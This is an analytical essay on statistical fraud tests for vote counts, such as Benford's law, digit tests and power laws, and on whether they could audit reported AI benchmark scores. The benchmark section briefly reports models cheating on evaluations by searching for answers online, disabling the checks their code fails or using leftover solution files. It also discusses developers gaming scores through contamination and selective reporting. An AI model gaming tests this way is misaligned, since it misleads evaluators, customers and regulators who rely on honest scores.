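# Statistical fraud tests and coordinated manipulation, in elections and in reported AI evaluation scores

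## Vote counts, AI scores and what a statistical audit can ask

Election forensics uses statistics to look for fraud in the published results of an election. The analyst needs only the official numbers, not ballots or witnesses, and asks whether an honest election would be likely to produce numbers like these. *A Guide to Election Forensics* (Hicken and Mebane, 2017) explains that some of the methods resemble those accountants use to find invented figures in company books. Researchers have used election forensics to study elections in Russia, Uganda, Turkey, Venezuela and many other countries.

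AI developers also publish their models' scores on tests of ability and safety, and outsiders mostly have to take these numbers on trust. Customers use the scores to choose products, and regulators read them too. Whether an outsider could audit them in the same way, from the figures alone, depends on how vote counts and AI scores are produced and on what a statistical test can establish.

### From ballots to published counts

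A national election result is the sum of a very large number of small counts. A precinct is the smallest unit for which officials count and publish votes. In some countries it is a polling station, in others a ward or a single ballot box. The *Election Observation Handbook*, a manual for election observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), describes the usual procedure. When voting ends, officials seal the slot of the ballot box and account for the unused ballot papers. They then open the box, check that the number of ballots inside matches the number of signatures on the voter list, and count the votes.

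They then write the result on a form called the tally sheet. According to the ACE Project's *Statement of the Vote for a Voting Station*, part of an online reference work on running elections, the form records the number of ballots received, unused, spoiled and rejected, the number of people who voted, and the valid votes for each candidate. The counting officer signs it, and in some places the party representatives present can sign too. A higher commission adds up the sheets from its area and passes the total upward. The OSCE recommends posting each station's result at its door and publishing all the results online, so that parties can compare the official figures with the copies they collected on the night.

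Where authorities follow that advice, analysts have detailed data to test, whereas a national total alone gives them almost nothing. *Forensic analysis of the Turkey 2023 presidential election reveals extreme vote swings* (Klimek, Aykaç and Thurner, 2023) used official figures for 191,872 ballot boxes from the election's first round. The figures included each box's eligible voters, valid votes and votes for the incumbent, which are enough to calculate turnout and the incumbent's vote share for each box.

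Fraud can occur at several points and change the numbers in different ways. Suppose a precinct has 1,000 registered voters, and 600 of them vote, 300 for candidate A. Turnout is then 60% and A's share of the vote is 50%.

- **Added ballots.** Someone stuffs 100 extra ballots for A into the box. Turnout rises to 70% and A's share to 57%.
- **Moved votes.** Officials take 100 votes from A's opponents and credit them to A. Turnout stays at 60%, and A's share jumps to 67%.
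- **Invented totals.** Officials ignore the ballots and write down whatever figures they like, so the result need bear no relation to what the voters did.
- **Pressure or payment.** An employer threatens its workers, or a party hands out cash, before anyone votes. The ballots are genuine and the count is accurate.

*Election Forensics* (Lacasa and Fernández-Gracia, 2018) distinguishes vote rigging, which is tampering with the ballot box, from voter rigging, which is pressure on the voters themselves. Published figures do not always separate the two. If a party pays 100 people who would have stayed at home to turn out for A, the tally sheet shows 700 voters and 400 votes for A, the same as after the stuffing. It would also show the same if A's volunteers had persuaded those people by knocking on doors. The three cases cannot be distinguished from that precinct's figures alone, though comparing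 many precincts might help. Some abuses, such as keeping opposition candidates off the ballot, leave the count correct.

### How an AI score comes about

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) describes scoring a model in three steps: select the items (the individual questions or problems), score the model's answer to each one, and combine the item scores into one number. Typically, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0, and the published score is the mean. A model that gets 412 of 500 questions right scores 82.4%.

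Evaluators often run a test more than once, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on second-language teaching, gave each of nine models 1,000 tasks three times, producing 27,000 answers to grade. A simple program can check multiple-choice answers against a key, but another language model often grades essays and open problems, using a written marking scheme.

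A tester's choices can change a model's score. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that evaluate AI, covers many of these choices, including the wording of the prompt, the amount of reasoning the model may do, the company whose servers run it, and the way repeated attempts are combined. Suppose a model solves each task in a set half the time. Its average over all attempts is 50%. If a task instead counts as solved when any one of four independent attempts succeeds, the same model scores about 94%. Reporting either figure is honest, provided the developer says which rule it used. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards institute NIST, described consistent practices for valid and reproducible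 evaluation as only beginning to emerge.

Scores reach the public mainly through model reports, which developers release with new models, and leaderboards, which are websites that rank models from many developers. Often only the average score is published. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which set out to put many benchmarks on a common scale, used average scores because results for individual questions were not public for many of them. On MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, the average reduces about 16,000 marked answers to one percentage. Publishing only that percentage is like publishing a national vote total without the precinct counts.

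A safety evaluation tests whether a model has a dangerous ability or behaves unsafely. Testers might measure how well a model breaks into computer networks, how often it deceives its user when deception would help it finish a task, or whether a determined user can talk it out of its refusals. Like benchmarks, many of these tests have items, runs, grading and an average. A developer usually wants a high score in mathematics but may want a low score in hacking, which could make the model easier to release. A low score is also easy to get without lying, since a tester who makes little effort to draw out an ability will tend to find less of it.

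### Misreporting and gaming

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) calls benchmarks "an important lever for marketing", and few people in the industry would disagree. A developer can get a better score than its model deserves in two quite different ways.

Misreporting is publishing a score that the stated test did not produce. For example, a report might give 86% when the run gave 81%, or when no run took place. In gaming, the reported score is real, but it was obtained in a way that keeps it from reflecting the ability it should measure.

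The best-known cause of such a score is contamination, the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model may remember an answer instead of working it out, and will do so again each time someone repeats the test. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) notes that public benchmarks may leak into training data or be added deliberately, and that AI evaluations lack the proctors and identity checks used in important human exams. A model can also cheat during the test without its developer's help. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists models that search for the answers online, switch off the checks that their code fails, or find solution files left in the test environment.

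Selective reporting means running several models, versions or settings and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined this practice on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users compare two anonymous answers and their votes rank the models. Some developers could test several variants privately and publish only the best one. Its score is a real measurement, but it is partly due to luck. In the paper's simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points over a single submission, enough for a weaker family of models to overtake a stronger one.

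Misreporting an AI score is roughly like inventing a vote total, since the published number is false. Contamination is closer to vote buying, where the count is right but the damage happened before counting began. An auditor who proves that a developer copied its scores correctly has ruled out misreporting but learned nothing about contamination.

### What a test can establish

A distributional test judges published numbers only by comparing their distribution with a model of honest numbers. Suppose an analyst has candidate A's counts from 100 precincts, each count in the hundreds, and assumes that in an honest count every last digit from 0 to 9 is equally likely. About 20 of the 100 counts should then end in 0 or 5. People who make up numbers tend to favor round ones, so the analyst decides in advance to flag the election if 28 or more counts end in 0 or 5.

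A test's false alarm rate is the share of honest cases that it flags. If the assumption about last digits holds and the precincts are independent, an honest election reaches 28 by chance about 3.4% of the time. Raising the threshold to 35 would make false alarms very rare, but the test would miss more frauds.

Power is the share of manipulated cases that a test flags. It depends on what the manipulators did, so unlike the false alarm rate, it has no single value. If officials invented all 100 counts and ended 40% of them in 0 or 5, the test flags them 99.5% of the time. If they invented only 20 of the counts and ended 40% of those in 0 or 5, it flags them about 20% of the time. If they let a computer pick the last digits at random, it flags them 3.4% of the time, the same rate as for honest officials.

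Now suppose the election passes. How reassuring is that? By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that the election was honest by

(1 − false alarm rate) / (1 − power),

which is the chance that an honest election passes divided by the chance that a manipulated one does. For an analyst who began by thinking honesty and manipulation equally likely, the three cases come out like this:

| The manipulation the analyst has in mind | Power | Probability of honesty after a pass |
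|---|---|---|
| All 100 counts invented, 40% ending in 0 or 5 | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| 20 of the 100 counts invented in the same way | 20% | 55% |
| Counts invented with random last digits | 3.4% | 50% |

The test and the data are the same in every row. A pass nearly rules out clumsy invention, but it is no evidence against fraud by someone with a random number generator. Hicken and Mebane write that the absence of telltale patterns "is not evidence that there are no frauds". Taken literally, this is a little too strong, since a pass is evidence against the frauds that the test usually catches. It seems right as advice about real elections, because the analyst rarely knows which row applies.

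A flag is also hard to interpret, because the 3.4% is only as reliable as the model of honest numbers behind it. Klimek, Yegorov and colleagues (2012), in *It's not the voting that's democracy, it's the counting*, stress that analysts must establish what fair results look like before calling any pattern suspicious. The best-known candidate for such a model is Benford's law, by which low leading digits are more frequent than high ones, but whether it describes honest vote counts is disputed. Bochsler, Medzihorsky and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of Electoral Irregularities by Statistical Methods*, a report for the Council of Europe's Venice Commission, attribute the difficulty to the lack of any "physics" of voting from which a model could be derived. They conclude that the real rates of false alarms and missed frauds are unknown.

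They also warn against running many tests and reporting whichever one fails. If ten independent tests each have a 5% false alarm rate, at least one of them will flag an honest election about 40% of the time. The problem gets worse if the analyst chooses the tests after looking at the data.

More careful modelling might fix some of this, but it would help less against a manipulator who knows the tests. Bochsler and colleagues hold that a skilled adversary can always fabricate results that pass any given set of tests, and that no test has high power against every alternative. A ruling party that employs a statistician is such an adversary, and an AI company could be one too. If manipulated results can look as regular as honest ones, what can an audit of published numbers show?

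## Digit tests on vote counts

A digit test is the simplest kind of distributional test. The analyst takes a list of vote counts, picks a digit position (first, second or last) and tallies how often each numeral appears there. The test doesn't require turnout figures, maps or earlier results, which makes it attractive in countries that publish little. *Election Fraud*, a methods paper on digit tests, identifies two assumptions they share, either of which can be false: the analyst knows how the digits of honest counts behave, and the digits of fraudulent counts behave differently.

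### Benford's law

In 1881 Simon Newcomb noticed that in books of logarithms the pages for numbers beginning with 1, 2 or 3 were more worn than the rest. Several decades later Frank Benford found the same preference for low leading digits in populations, river areas and X-ray voltages, as Eigen, Miller and Dayaratna recount in *A Novel Benford-Based Approach for Detecting Statistical Anomalies in Precinct-Level Election Data*. The law that carries Benford's name gives the probability that a number's first digit is d as

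log₁₀(1 + 1/d), for d = 1 to 9.

For the second digit, the analyst adds up every opening pair that ends in d. A second digit of 0, for instance, can come from a number starting 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90. The probability is

the sum over k = 1 to 9 of log₁₀(1 + 1/(10k + d)), for d = 0 to 9.

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | – | 30.1% | 17.6% | 12.5% | 9.7% | 7.9% | 6.7% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 4.6% |
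| Second | 12.0% | 11.4% | 10.9% | 10.4% | 10.0% | 9.7% | 9.3% | 9.0% | 8.8% | 8.5% |

The first digits fall away steeply, while the second digits are nearly even, with a mean of 4.187.

An example from *Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud* (Deckert, Myagkov and Ordeshook, 2011) helps show where the logarithm comes from. A $100 investment that doubles every year takes twelve months to reach $200, about seven more to reach $300, and about five more to reach $400. Going from $900 to $1,000 takes less than two months. Growing from $100 to $1,000 takes about 40 months in total, and the balance begins with 1 for 30% of that time. The same pattern then repeats from $1,000.

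A quantity that grows at a constant percentage rate covers equal distances on a logarithmic scale in equal times. On that scale, the stretch from 1 to 2 is 30.1% of the distance from 1 to 10. Many kinds of data behave as if they were scattered fairly smoothly along such a scale. If they cover several powers of ten, about 30% of the values start with 1, because local bumps tend to average out across the ranges 1 to 2, 10 to 20, 100 to 200 and so on. Data within a single power of ten get no such averaging, so their first digits directly reflect the shape of their distribution.

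"Several orders of magnitude" is only a rule of thumb. In *A Widespread Error in the Use of Benford's Law*, Hill (2020) proved that a wide range is not necessary, since one distribution running from 100 to 1,000 follows the law exactly. He also proved that a wide range is not sufficient, since a uniform distribution never follows the law, however far apart its ends are. The largest value in a Benford distribution must still be at least ten times the smallest, because otherwise some leading digits would be missing or cut short.

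### Why first digits fail for votes

Precinct vote counts often have that problem. Suppose every precinct casts between 800 and 1,200 votes, and each of two candidates gets between 45% and 55% of them. Each candidate's counts then lie between 360 and 660. Most begin with 4 or 5, a few begin with 3 or 6, and none begin with 1. Under Benford's law, about 30% would begin with 1.

Deckert and colleagues credit the political scientist Henry Brady with the general point that in a competitive two-candidate race in districts of 100 to 1,000 voters, the most common first digit will be 4, 5 or 6. This is true if most districts are near the top of that range. If district sizes were spread evenly from 100 to 1,000 and the candidates split each district exactly in half, the counts would run from 50 to 500, and 1, 2, 3 and 4 would be equally common first digits. Both patterns depart from Benford's law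 without any fraud, because the first digit mostly reflects how large the authorities made the precincts and how popular the candidate was.

### The second-digit test

Testing the second digit instead of the first reduces the problem. Counts between 360 and 660 run through the second digits 0 to 9 about three times, so precinct size matters less. Luis Pericchi and David Torres applied the idea to Venezuela's 2004 recall referendum. Mebane (2006) developed it into a general test for precinct counts in *Election forensics: Vote counts and Benford's law*, with examples from Florida and Mexico.

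The analyst can run the second-digit test in two ways. The first is a chi-squared test, which uses all ten digits. For each digit, the analyst squares the difference between the observed and expected number of occurrences and divides by the expected number, then adds up the ten results. A total above 16.9 counts as a deviation at the 5% level. The second, simpler way is to compare the mean second digit with 4.187, the mean expected under Benford's frequencies. If those frequencies hold, the mean of 1,000 independent second digits will fall between about 3.95 and 4.42 in 99% of cases.

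The number of precincts affects both versions of the test. Cano-Rodríguez (2025), in *How Much Is Too Much?*, calculated the effect for first digits by mixing Benford numbers with numbers whose digits were evenly distributed. With 100 numbers, about 39% had to come from the evenly distributed group before the expected chi-squared value reached the 5% threshold. With a million, less than half a percent was enough. The test can therefore miss large departures from Benford's law in small data sets and flag tiny ones in national data. Because of this sensitivity to sample size, Pericchi and Torres (2012), in *Quick Anomaly Detection by the Newcomb-Benford Law*, replaced ordinary significance tests with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. They also adjusted the expected frequencies for the maximum number of voters in a voting unit.

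The result can also depend on the level at which votes are totaled. In the Venezuelan referendum, second digits departed from Benford's law when Pericchi and Torres tallied votes by notebook, a subdivision of the voting center. *Forensic Analysis of the Venezuelan Recall Referendum* (2012) reports that the same votes totaled by center fitted the law for every option. Honest errors in the notebooks might explain the difference, or totaling by center might mask fraud, and the test cannot distinguish between these explanations. Mebane's 2006 paper likewise found the method useful for precincts but not for individual voting machines, at least under some ways of assigning voters to machines.

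Mebane's early argument for expecting Benford second digits in honest votes was that voting combines many random choices (whether to vote, for whom, with what mistakes), and that mixtures of random processes can produce Benford-like digits. Deckert and colleagues think this argument is far too weak, because fraud is often decentralized too. When local officials each use their own methods, fraud adds one more random process to the mixture and could just as well improve the fit.

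### The last-digit test

Beber and Scacco (2012), in *What the Numbers Say*, examine last digits instead of leading ones. They start from the claim that all ten last digits are equally common in honest counts. Any ten consecutive counts, such as 230 to 239, contain each last digit once. Where counts become rarer as they rise through such a run, low last digits get slightly more than their share. On the other side of the distribution's peak, high last digits do, and the two effects roughly cancel. Beber and Scacco prove that they cancel exactly under certain conditions, and their simulations with eight families of distributions show that the result is robust. It breaks down when the counts hardly vary (a standard deviation below about 10), when many counts are very small, or when many equal a fixed maximum.

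Beber and Scacco's second claim is that people are bad at making up random digits. In one experiment they review, 458 students each wrote a sequence of 25 digits, and 70% of them never put the same digit twice in a row, which would happen in only 8% of random sequences. Subjects in several experiments also favored 1, 2 and 3 and pairs of neighboring digits such as 1 and 2. Paying them to randomize well did not eliminate these biases. Outside the laboratory, the US Office of Research Integrity found uneven last digits in three cases in which medical researchers had allegedly invented data, and all three more or less admitted wrongdoing.

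So this test, unlike the second-digit test, comes with a reason to expect invented counts to look different. Deckert and colleagues, who are very critical of Benford's law, praise this approach for starting from how people commit fraud.

Beber and Scacco tried the test on Sweden's 2002 parliamentary election, which had drawn no allegations of fraud, and on Nigeria's 2003 presidential election, where fraud was widely alleged. Sweden's 5,976 wards passed. For Nigeria they had handwritten sheets from all 204 wards of Plateau state, and the last digits failed in all four columns they tested: votes for each of the two main parties, registered voters and total votes. When wards were tested individually, almost three times as many failed as would be expected by chance.

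The detailed results from Nigeria fit the psychological research less well than the main finding does. The Nigerian counts had too many final zeros, whereas laboratory subjects had tended to avoid zero. Repeated digits were not unusually rare either. Once Beber and Scacco left out the counts ending in zero, the remaining unevenness was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.11). They argue against the obvious innocent explanation, that tired officials rounded their figures. Someone who honestly rounds a total, they say, will usually leave a sheet on which the party votes do not add up to it, and the wards with many addition errors were generally not the ones with suspicious digits. They suggest that officials chose a round total first and then worked backward to party votes that added up to it. This seems the better explanation, but it is a theory about rounding, so much of the experimental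 research on random digits is not relevant to it.

The test also detects only some kinds of fraud. It can catch officials who make up whole counts in their heads, but ballot stuffing and voter intimidation don't produce unusual patterns in the last digits. In Plateau state, most wards with implausibly high turnout did not show such patterns.

Eigen and colleagues have since proposed a related test for American precincts, based on how often the last two digits of a vote count match. In counts with enough digits, they should match about one time in ten. The procedure first fits a smooth distribution to each candidate's precinct counts in a county and checks by simulation that this distribution would produce the expected share of matching pairs. If it does, the procedure tests the real counts and flags the county for further investigation if their share differs from the expected one. The preliminary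 check is an improvement because it excludes places where even honest counts would fail.

### Simulated elections, fair and fraudulent

Measuring how often the second-digit test is right requires elections known to be honest, so Deckert and colleagues simulated them. Each election had two candidates, 1,000 districts and turnout between 40% and 60%. Voters held positions on two issues, and those who voted chose the candidate closest to them. In one series, all the districts in an election had the same number of eligible voters (1,000, 10,000 or 20,000). In the other, district sizes varied around those averages, with smaller districts more common than larger ones. The winner took a narrow, moderate or large majority.

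To simulate fraud, the program then moved between 0% and 30% of the loser's votes in each district, 15% on average, to the winner. Deckert and colleagues calculated each candidate's mean second digit before and after the transfer, and flagged any mean that differed significantly from 4.187 at the 1% level.

| Simulated districts | Flagged when fair | Flagged when fraudulent | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
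|---|---|---|---|
| Constant size | 80 of 102 (78%) | 72 of 102 (71%) | 0.9 |
| Varying size | 57 of 170 (34%) | 68 of 170 (40%) | 1.2 |
| Varying size, average of 1,000 voters only | 26 of 70 (37%) | 31 of 70 (44%) | 1.2 |

A test at the 1% level should flag about one honest mean in a hundred, but this one flagged at least a third of them. When district sizes were constant, it flagged honest elections more often than fraudulent ones.

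A flag multiplies the odds of fraud by the likelihood ratio in the table, which is the power divided by the false alarm rate. In the series with varying sizes, the ratio is 68/57, or about 1.2, so an analyst who starts out 50% sure that there was fraud should be about 54% sure after a flag. A pass changes the probability even less, raising the probability of honesty from 50% to about 53%. Deckert and colleagues compare the test to tossing a coin, which is only a slight exaggeration.

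In some cells, the test flagged more of the fraudulent elections, but it also flagged many of the matching honest ones. With a 55–45 split and districts averaging 10,000 voters, it flagged the winner's count in 12 of 15 fraudulent elections and in 9 of the same 15 before the fraud. The loser's count, from which votes were taken, passed all 15 times.

Part of the reason is that Benford's law does not depend on the unit of measurement. If a set of numbers follows it, the same numbers cut by 15% follow it too. The Heritage Foundation (2024), an American think tank, argues that a Benford test would almost surely miss fraud that switches a fixed percentage of votes between candidates. The simulated fraud varied the percentage but still mostly rescaled the loser's counts.

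### Ukraine and Russia

Deckert and colleagues then turned to real elections. Ukraine's 2004 presidential runoff was close to an experiment because it was held twice, with the same candidates and voters but with most of the fraud gone the second time. In November the election commission declared Viktor Yanukovich the winner over Viktor Yushchenko. Some of Yanukovich's strongholds reported turnout above 100%. An official in the president's administration testified that the commission's count included 1.1 million votes that were missing from a parallel computer system in the president's office. After mass protests, the Supreme Court ordered a rerun. Large numbers of observers came for the December vote, which Yushchenko won by 52% to 44%.

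Across Ukraine's 755 rayons, or counties, the mean second digit of the turnout figures was 4.22 in the fraudulent November round and 4.39 in the clean one. The fraudulent round was closer to 4.187, the mean expected under Benford's law, even though much of the fraud consisted of invented turnout. The mean second digit of Yushchenko's vote counts was 4.21 in both rounds, and that of Yanukovich's was 4.37 in the fraudulent round and 4.28 in the clean one.

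With 755 units, chance alone can move the mean from an honest count by about 0.2 in either direction, so all six of these figures are compatible with Benford's law at the 5% level. Deckert and colleagues therefore read too much into the numbers when they remark that anyone who trusted the test would suspect the December vote more than the November one. The fair conclusion is that the test missed a fraud of between 5% and 10% of the national vote, at least in county data.

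Their 2007 case is harder to explain away. In that year's parliamentary election, Yanukovich's Party of Regions needed its Socialist allies to pass the 3% threshold for seats. When it became clear the Socialists would fall short, officials in about 350 of the 2,455 precincts in Donetsk, Yanukovich's home region, moved between 100,000 and 160,000 votes from Regions to the Socialists. This was less than a tenth of the Regions vote there, but more than half of the Socialists' 190,000, and perhaps more than four-fifths.

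Deckert and colleagues left out counts below 100 and found a mean second digit of 4.08 for the Socialists and 3.66 for Regions. The inflated Socialist counts fitted better than the Regions counts, although one would expect the Socialist counts to fail the test and the Regions counts to largely pass. Only 353 Socialist counts were large enough to include, about as many as there were manipulated precincts, so the test probably passed a set of mostly falsified numbers.

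Deckert and colleagues give a mundane explanation for the low Regions figure in a footnote. In the 530 large precincts where the party won 1,000 votes or more, the mean second digit was 1.00. In the remaining 1,841 precincts it was 4.43. Precincts in Ukraine rarely have more than 2,500 voters, so a four-digit count is likely to be something like 1,050 or 1,180, with a second digit of 0 or 1. The test therefore flagged Regions largely because of precinct size, which also ruins the first-digit test.

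One study of Russia's 2008 presidential election ranked the regions by how far the mean second digit of Dmitry Medvedev's precinct counts lay from 4.187. Observers and earlier research had identified a handful of ethnic republics, including Bashkortostan, as the places with the most blatant falsification. Bashkortostan reported 90% turnout with 88% for Medvedev, but its mean was 4.219, close enough to pass, and it ranked 71st. Ingushetia ranked 8th, Tatarstan 17th and Chechnya 20th. Khanti-Mansi, St. Petersburg and Archangel ranked at the top, though they were less obvious places to suspect fraud.

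The ranking is rougher evidence than the Ukrainian cases. Nobody has an independent record of which Russian precincts were honest, and regions had between 53 and 3,301 precincts. With only 53 precincts, chance can easily shift a region's mean by half a point or more, so some regions may rank high because they are small. But Bashkortostan's pass, the more damaging result, does not depend on the ranking.

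### Mebane's reply

Walter Mebane (2011) replied in the same journal with *Comment on "Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud"*. He begins by conceding the main point, that a mean second digit significantly different from 4.187 is not evidence of fraud. He disagrees with Deckert and colleagues about how they reached that conclusion and whether a better second-digit test is possible.

Mebane first objects that Deckert and colleagues tested the wrong thing by treating the second-digit test as an application of Benford's law. A process that follows the law does so in any number base, and vote counts do not follow it even for first digits in base 10. The law therefore does not apply to them, and Mebane prefers the name "second-digit Benford-like tests". This objection is correct, but it does not help the test much. Without the law, 4.187 is only a second-digit mean that some precinct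 data happen to match, and the test needs another justification. The 2006 paper also used chi-squared tests on all ten numerals, while Deckert and colleagues mostly used the mean, which can look right when the frequencies are wrong. That difference does not help the test either, because Mebane and Kirill Kalinin had themselves used second-digit means on Russian elections in 2010.

Mebane criticizes the simulations most harshly. He argues that the test was bound to fail because they draw their random components from normal distributions, whose second digits do not generally match Benford's frequencies. He adds that no real electorate behaves like points on a two-dimensional map, and that Deckert and colleagues never checked whether the simulated digits resembled those of any actual election. This criticism has some merit. Even in the series with varying sizes, the smallest district was three-quarters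 as large as the average, whereas the real precincts that Deckert and colleagues describe range from about 100 to 2,500 voters. The 34% false alarm rate applies to their model and should not be used as an estimate for real elections.

But real elections raise false alarms too. Votes for president in Los Angeles in 2000 and 2004 departed strongly from the expected second digits, yet Mebane writes that "no reasonable person believes" a massive fraud happened there and everyone overlooked it.

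Mebane also says that the data were too highly aggregated. Precincts of 10,000 or 20,000 voters do not exist, and the 2004 Ukrainian data are for whole counties, whereas Mebane's method is for precincts. This is true of Ukraine 2004, so the most dramatic of the real cases does not test the method Mebane proposed. The objection does not apply to Donetsk or Russia, where Deckert and colleagues used precinct counts. It also does little to weaken the simulation results, because the districts averaging 1,000 voters gave the same likelihood ratio as the full set.

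Mebane argues that other signs of fraud in Russia, such as suspiciously round turnout figures, were perhaps even stronger in ordinary regions than in the ethnic republics. If so, some of the regions that surprisingly rank at the top may belong there, but this would not explain why Bashkortostan passed the test.

The reply's positive argument concerns strategic voting, which means supporting a less preferred candidate to keep out a worse one. This causes systematic gains for some candidates and losses for others, which shift the second digits of their counts. *Second-digit Tests for Voters' Election Strategies and Election Fraud* (Mebane 2012) describes such patterns for strategic voting and gerrymandered districts, along with distinctive ones for coercion. On this view, the expected second-digit mean varies by election instead of always being 4.187, and only a deviation from an election's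 own expected mean would suggest fraud.

This is the most persuasive part of the reply, but accepting it means giving up much of the test's original appeal. Mebane wrote in 2006 that "all that is needed are the vote counts themselves". An analyst who must first work out how voters were behaving also needs polls, district boundaries and knowledge of the parties. Deckert and colleagues had asked for that kind of theory of voter behavior. They had also criticized the lack of one behind Sobyanin's log-rank test, an older fraud indicator that also borrowed a pattern from other fields.

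After the exchange, the simulations remain a warning about what can happen, not a measurement. The county data from Ukraine are weak evidence about precinct tests. Donetsk and Bashkortostan are still evidence against the simple test, and both sides agree that a departure from 4.187 does not by itself indicate fraud.

Mebane (2013), in *Using Vote Counts' Digits to Diagnose Strategies and Frauds*, applied second-digit and last-digit tests to precinct data from Russian elections between 2003 and 2012. The last-digit test flagged Medvedev's votes in 2008 but not Putin's in 2004 and 2012 or those of the ruling party, United Russia, in 2011. In 2012 it flagged the other candidates instead. The second-digit results made no more sense. The test flagged no candidate in a group of precincts where other evidence pointed to inflated counts in 2012, yet it flagged all five in precincts without those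 warning signs. Sample size may explain some of this, since the suspicious group was much smaller. Mebane also considers the possibility that officials faked their numbers with digit tests in mind, but concludes that simple use of either test is of questionable value.

After work on the United States, Germany, Canada and Mexico, Mebane found that the claim that departures from Benford's law indicate fraud "generally fails" (quoted in *Sociophysics in the mexican case*, 2014).

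### The 2020 US election

People still applied the weakest version of the test to the 2020 US presidential election. On November 7, four days after the vote, the website GNews published an article claiming that Joe Biden's precinct votes violated Benford's law, a sign of fraud according to the article. Truth or Fiction's *Does Benford's Law Prove Election Fraud in Biden Votes?* describes how the claim spread on Twitter. Logically Facts' *Benford's law* traces widely shared charts to a post by a user of the programming site GitHub.

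The GNews article relied on Benford's first-digit law. Physics World's *Benford's law and the 2020 US presidential election* explained at the time that in cities with precincts of similar size, a candidate with solid support will have many counts beginning with 4, 5 or 6. A candidate with little support there might get 8 votes in one precinct and 150 in another, which brings the counts closer to Benford's frequencies. This difference can explain the contrast between Biden's charts and Donald Trump's without fraud. In *Vote Data Patterns used to Delegitimize the Election Results*, Bak-Coleman, Wack and colleagues simulated honest counts and found that they also departed from the law.

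Another version used county totals in Pennsylvania, where Trump's numbers supposedly fitted Benford's law and Biden's did not. *Benford's Law and County-Level Votes in US Presidential Elections* notes that a major candidate's county totals usually range from three to seven digits, so they are more likely to fit the law than precinct totals are. By Hill's result, though, even a range that wide does not guarantee a fit.

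Some posts cited Mebane's second-digit test, and within days Mebane had written a paper on the misuse. He examined data from Fulton County, Allegheny County, Milwaukee and Chicago and found essentially no evidence of fraud. In *2020 presidential election analysis of Milwaukee County results using Benford's law*, Nigrini saw no sign of errors, intentional or otherwise. Kossovsky and Miller, in *Report on Benford's Law Analysis of 2020 Presidential Election Data*, reached the same result for the states, counties and precincts they examined. These analyses were useful as rebuttals, but they were weak evidence that the election was honest, just as the accusations were weak evidence of fraud, because the test barely separates fair elections from fraudulent ones.

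Althouse (2020) raised a better objection to the fact-checkers in a blog post, *To say "deviation from Benford's Law does not prove election fraud took place"*. Reuters had asked whether the digits proved fraud, and Althouse replied that evidence can be relevant without being proof. The principle is right, and the likelihood ratio is a way to apply it. In city precincts of similar size, the first digits of honest counts can be expected to deviate from Benford's Law anyway, so the ratio is close to 1.

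## Power laws and entropy in vote distributions

Digit tests use only one or two digits from each vote count. Since the late 1990s, physicists have studied the whole distribution of counts, such as how many candidates received few or many votes, or how many polling stations gave a party 50 votes, 51 votes and so on. They often found that these distributions follow simple curves. If honest elections always followed such a curve and manipulated ones did not, a bad fit would be a sign of fraud.

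### Votes per candidate in Brazil

Brazil's legislative elections are good material for this, because voters choose among thousands of individual candidates. The analyst divides each candidate's votes by the total number of voters to get a share v, then makes a histogram of N(v), the number of candidates at each share. In a power law, the frequency falls as a fixed power of the size:

N(v) = A / v^α

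Taking logarithms gives log N(v) = log A − α log v, so the points lie on a straight line with slope −α on a log-log plot.

An early study of the 1998 elections for state deputies found an exponent close to 1 across a hundredfold range of vote shares. *Generalized Zipf's Law in proportional voting processes*, by Lyra, Costa and colleagues, reports exponents of 1.03 for state deputies and 1.07 for federal deputies, based on results from 15 states. With an exponent of 1, about as many candidates get between 0.01% and 0.1% of the vote as get between 0.1% and 1%. The distribution for city councillors in 2000 was much steeper, with an exponent of 2.63, so each tenfold range of vote share contains about 1/43 as many candidates as the range below it.

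The power law's straight line fits only the middle of the distribution. *What do vote distributions reveal?* (Calvão, Crokidakis and Anteneodo, 2018) reports that in Rio de Janeiro's 2010 elections for deputies, the distribution was flat up to about 1,000 votes, followed a straight line from there to about 100,000, and dropped rapidly beyond that. The candidates in the last group are the ones who win seats, so the power law does not describe them. Lyra and colleagues have a formula that covers all three ranges, but it has four adjustable parameters.

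Lyra and colleagues also repeat an explanation for the exponent of 1. Suppose a candidate's share is the product of many independent factors, each reflecting some ability to win people over. The logarithm of the share is then a sum of many terms, so it roughly follows a bell curve. If the curve is wide, its middle is nearly flat, so shares in that range are spread almost evenly on a logarithmic scale, and the frequency of a share v is roughly proportional to 1/v. The same evenness produces Benford's law. This argument does not depend on whether officials counted the votes honestly.

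Honest elections don't share a single exponent either. Calvão and colleagues studied Brazilian elections from 1970 to 2012, under a military dictatorship and the democracy that replaced it, and found power laws under both. The exponent tended to rise over time, with a peak in 1986. The pattern therefore doesn't require free politics, though this doesn't prove that it survives fraud, since counts under a dictatorship can be accurate. *Sociofísica en el caso mexicano* (Ibarra López and Hernández-Saldaña, 2014) lists exponents for India's 1998 election from 0.97 in Goa to 2.06 in Haryana. In Mexico's legislative elections, the power law was visible over only a single factor of ten. An analyst who finds an exponent of 1.6 in a new country can't tell whether it is normal.

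### Sobyanin's rank line

In December 1993 Russians elected a parliament and voted on a new constitution, which needed a turnout of at least 50%. A group of researchers led by Alexander Sobyanin had worked for the presidential administration since 1991 and used a method developed by the Italian sociologist Vilfredo Pareto, according to Green Left's *Russian elections fraudulent*. The Jamestown Foundation's *Vote Fraud Found in Past Russian Elections* gives Sobyanin's estimate as 9 to 11 million fraudulent ballots, close to 20% of those cast. If that estimate was right, the constitution may not have passed.

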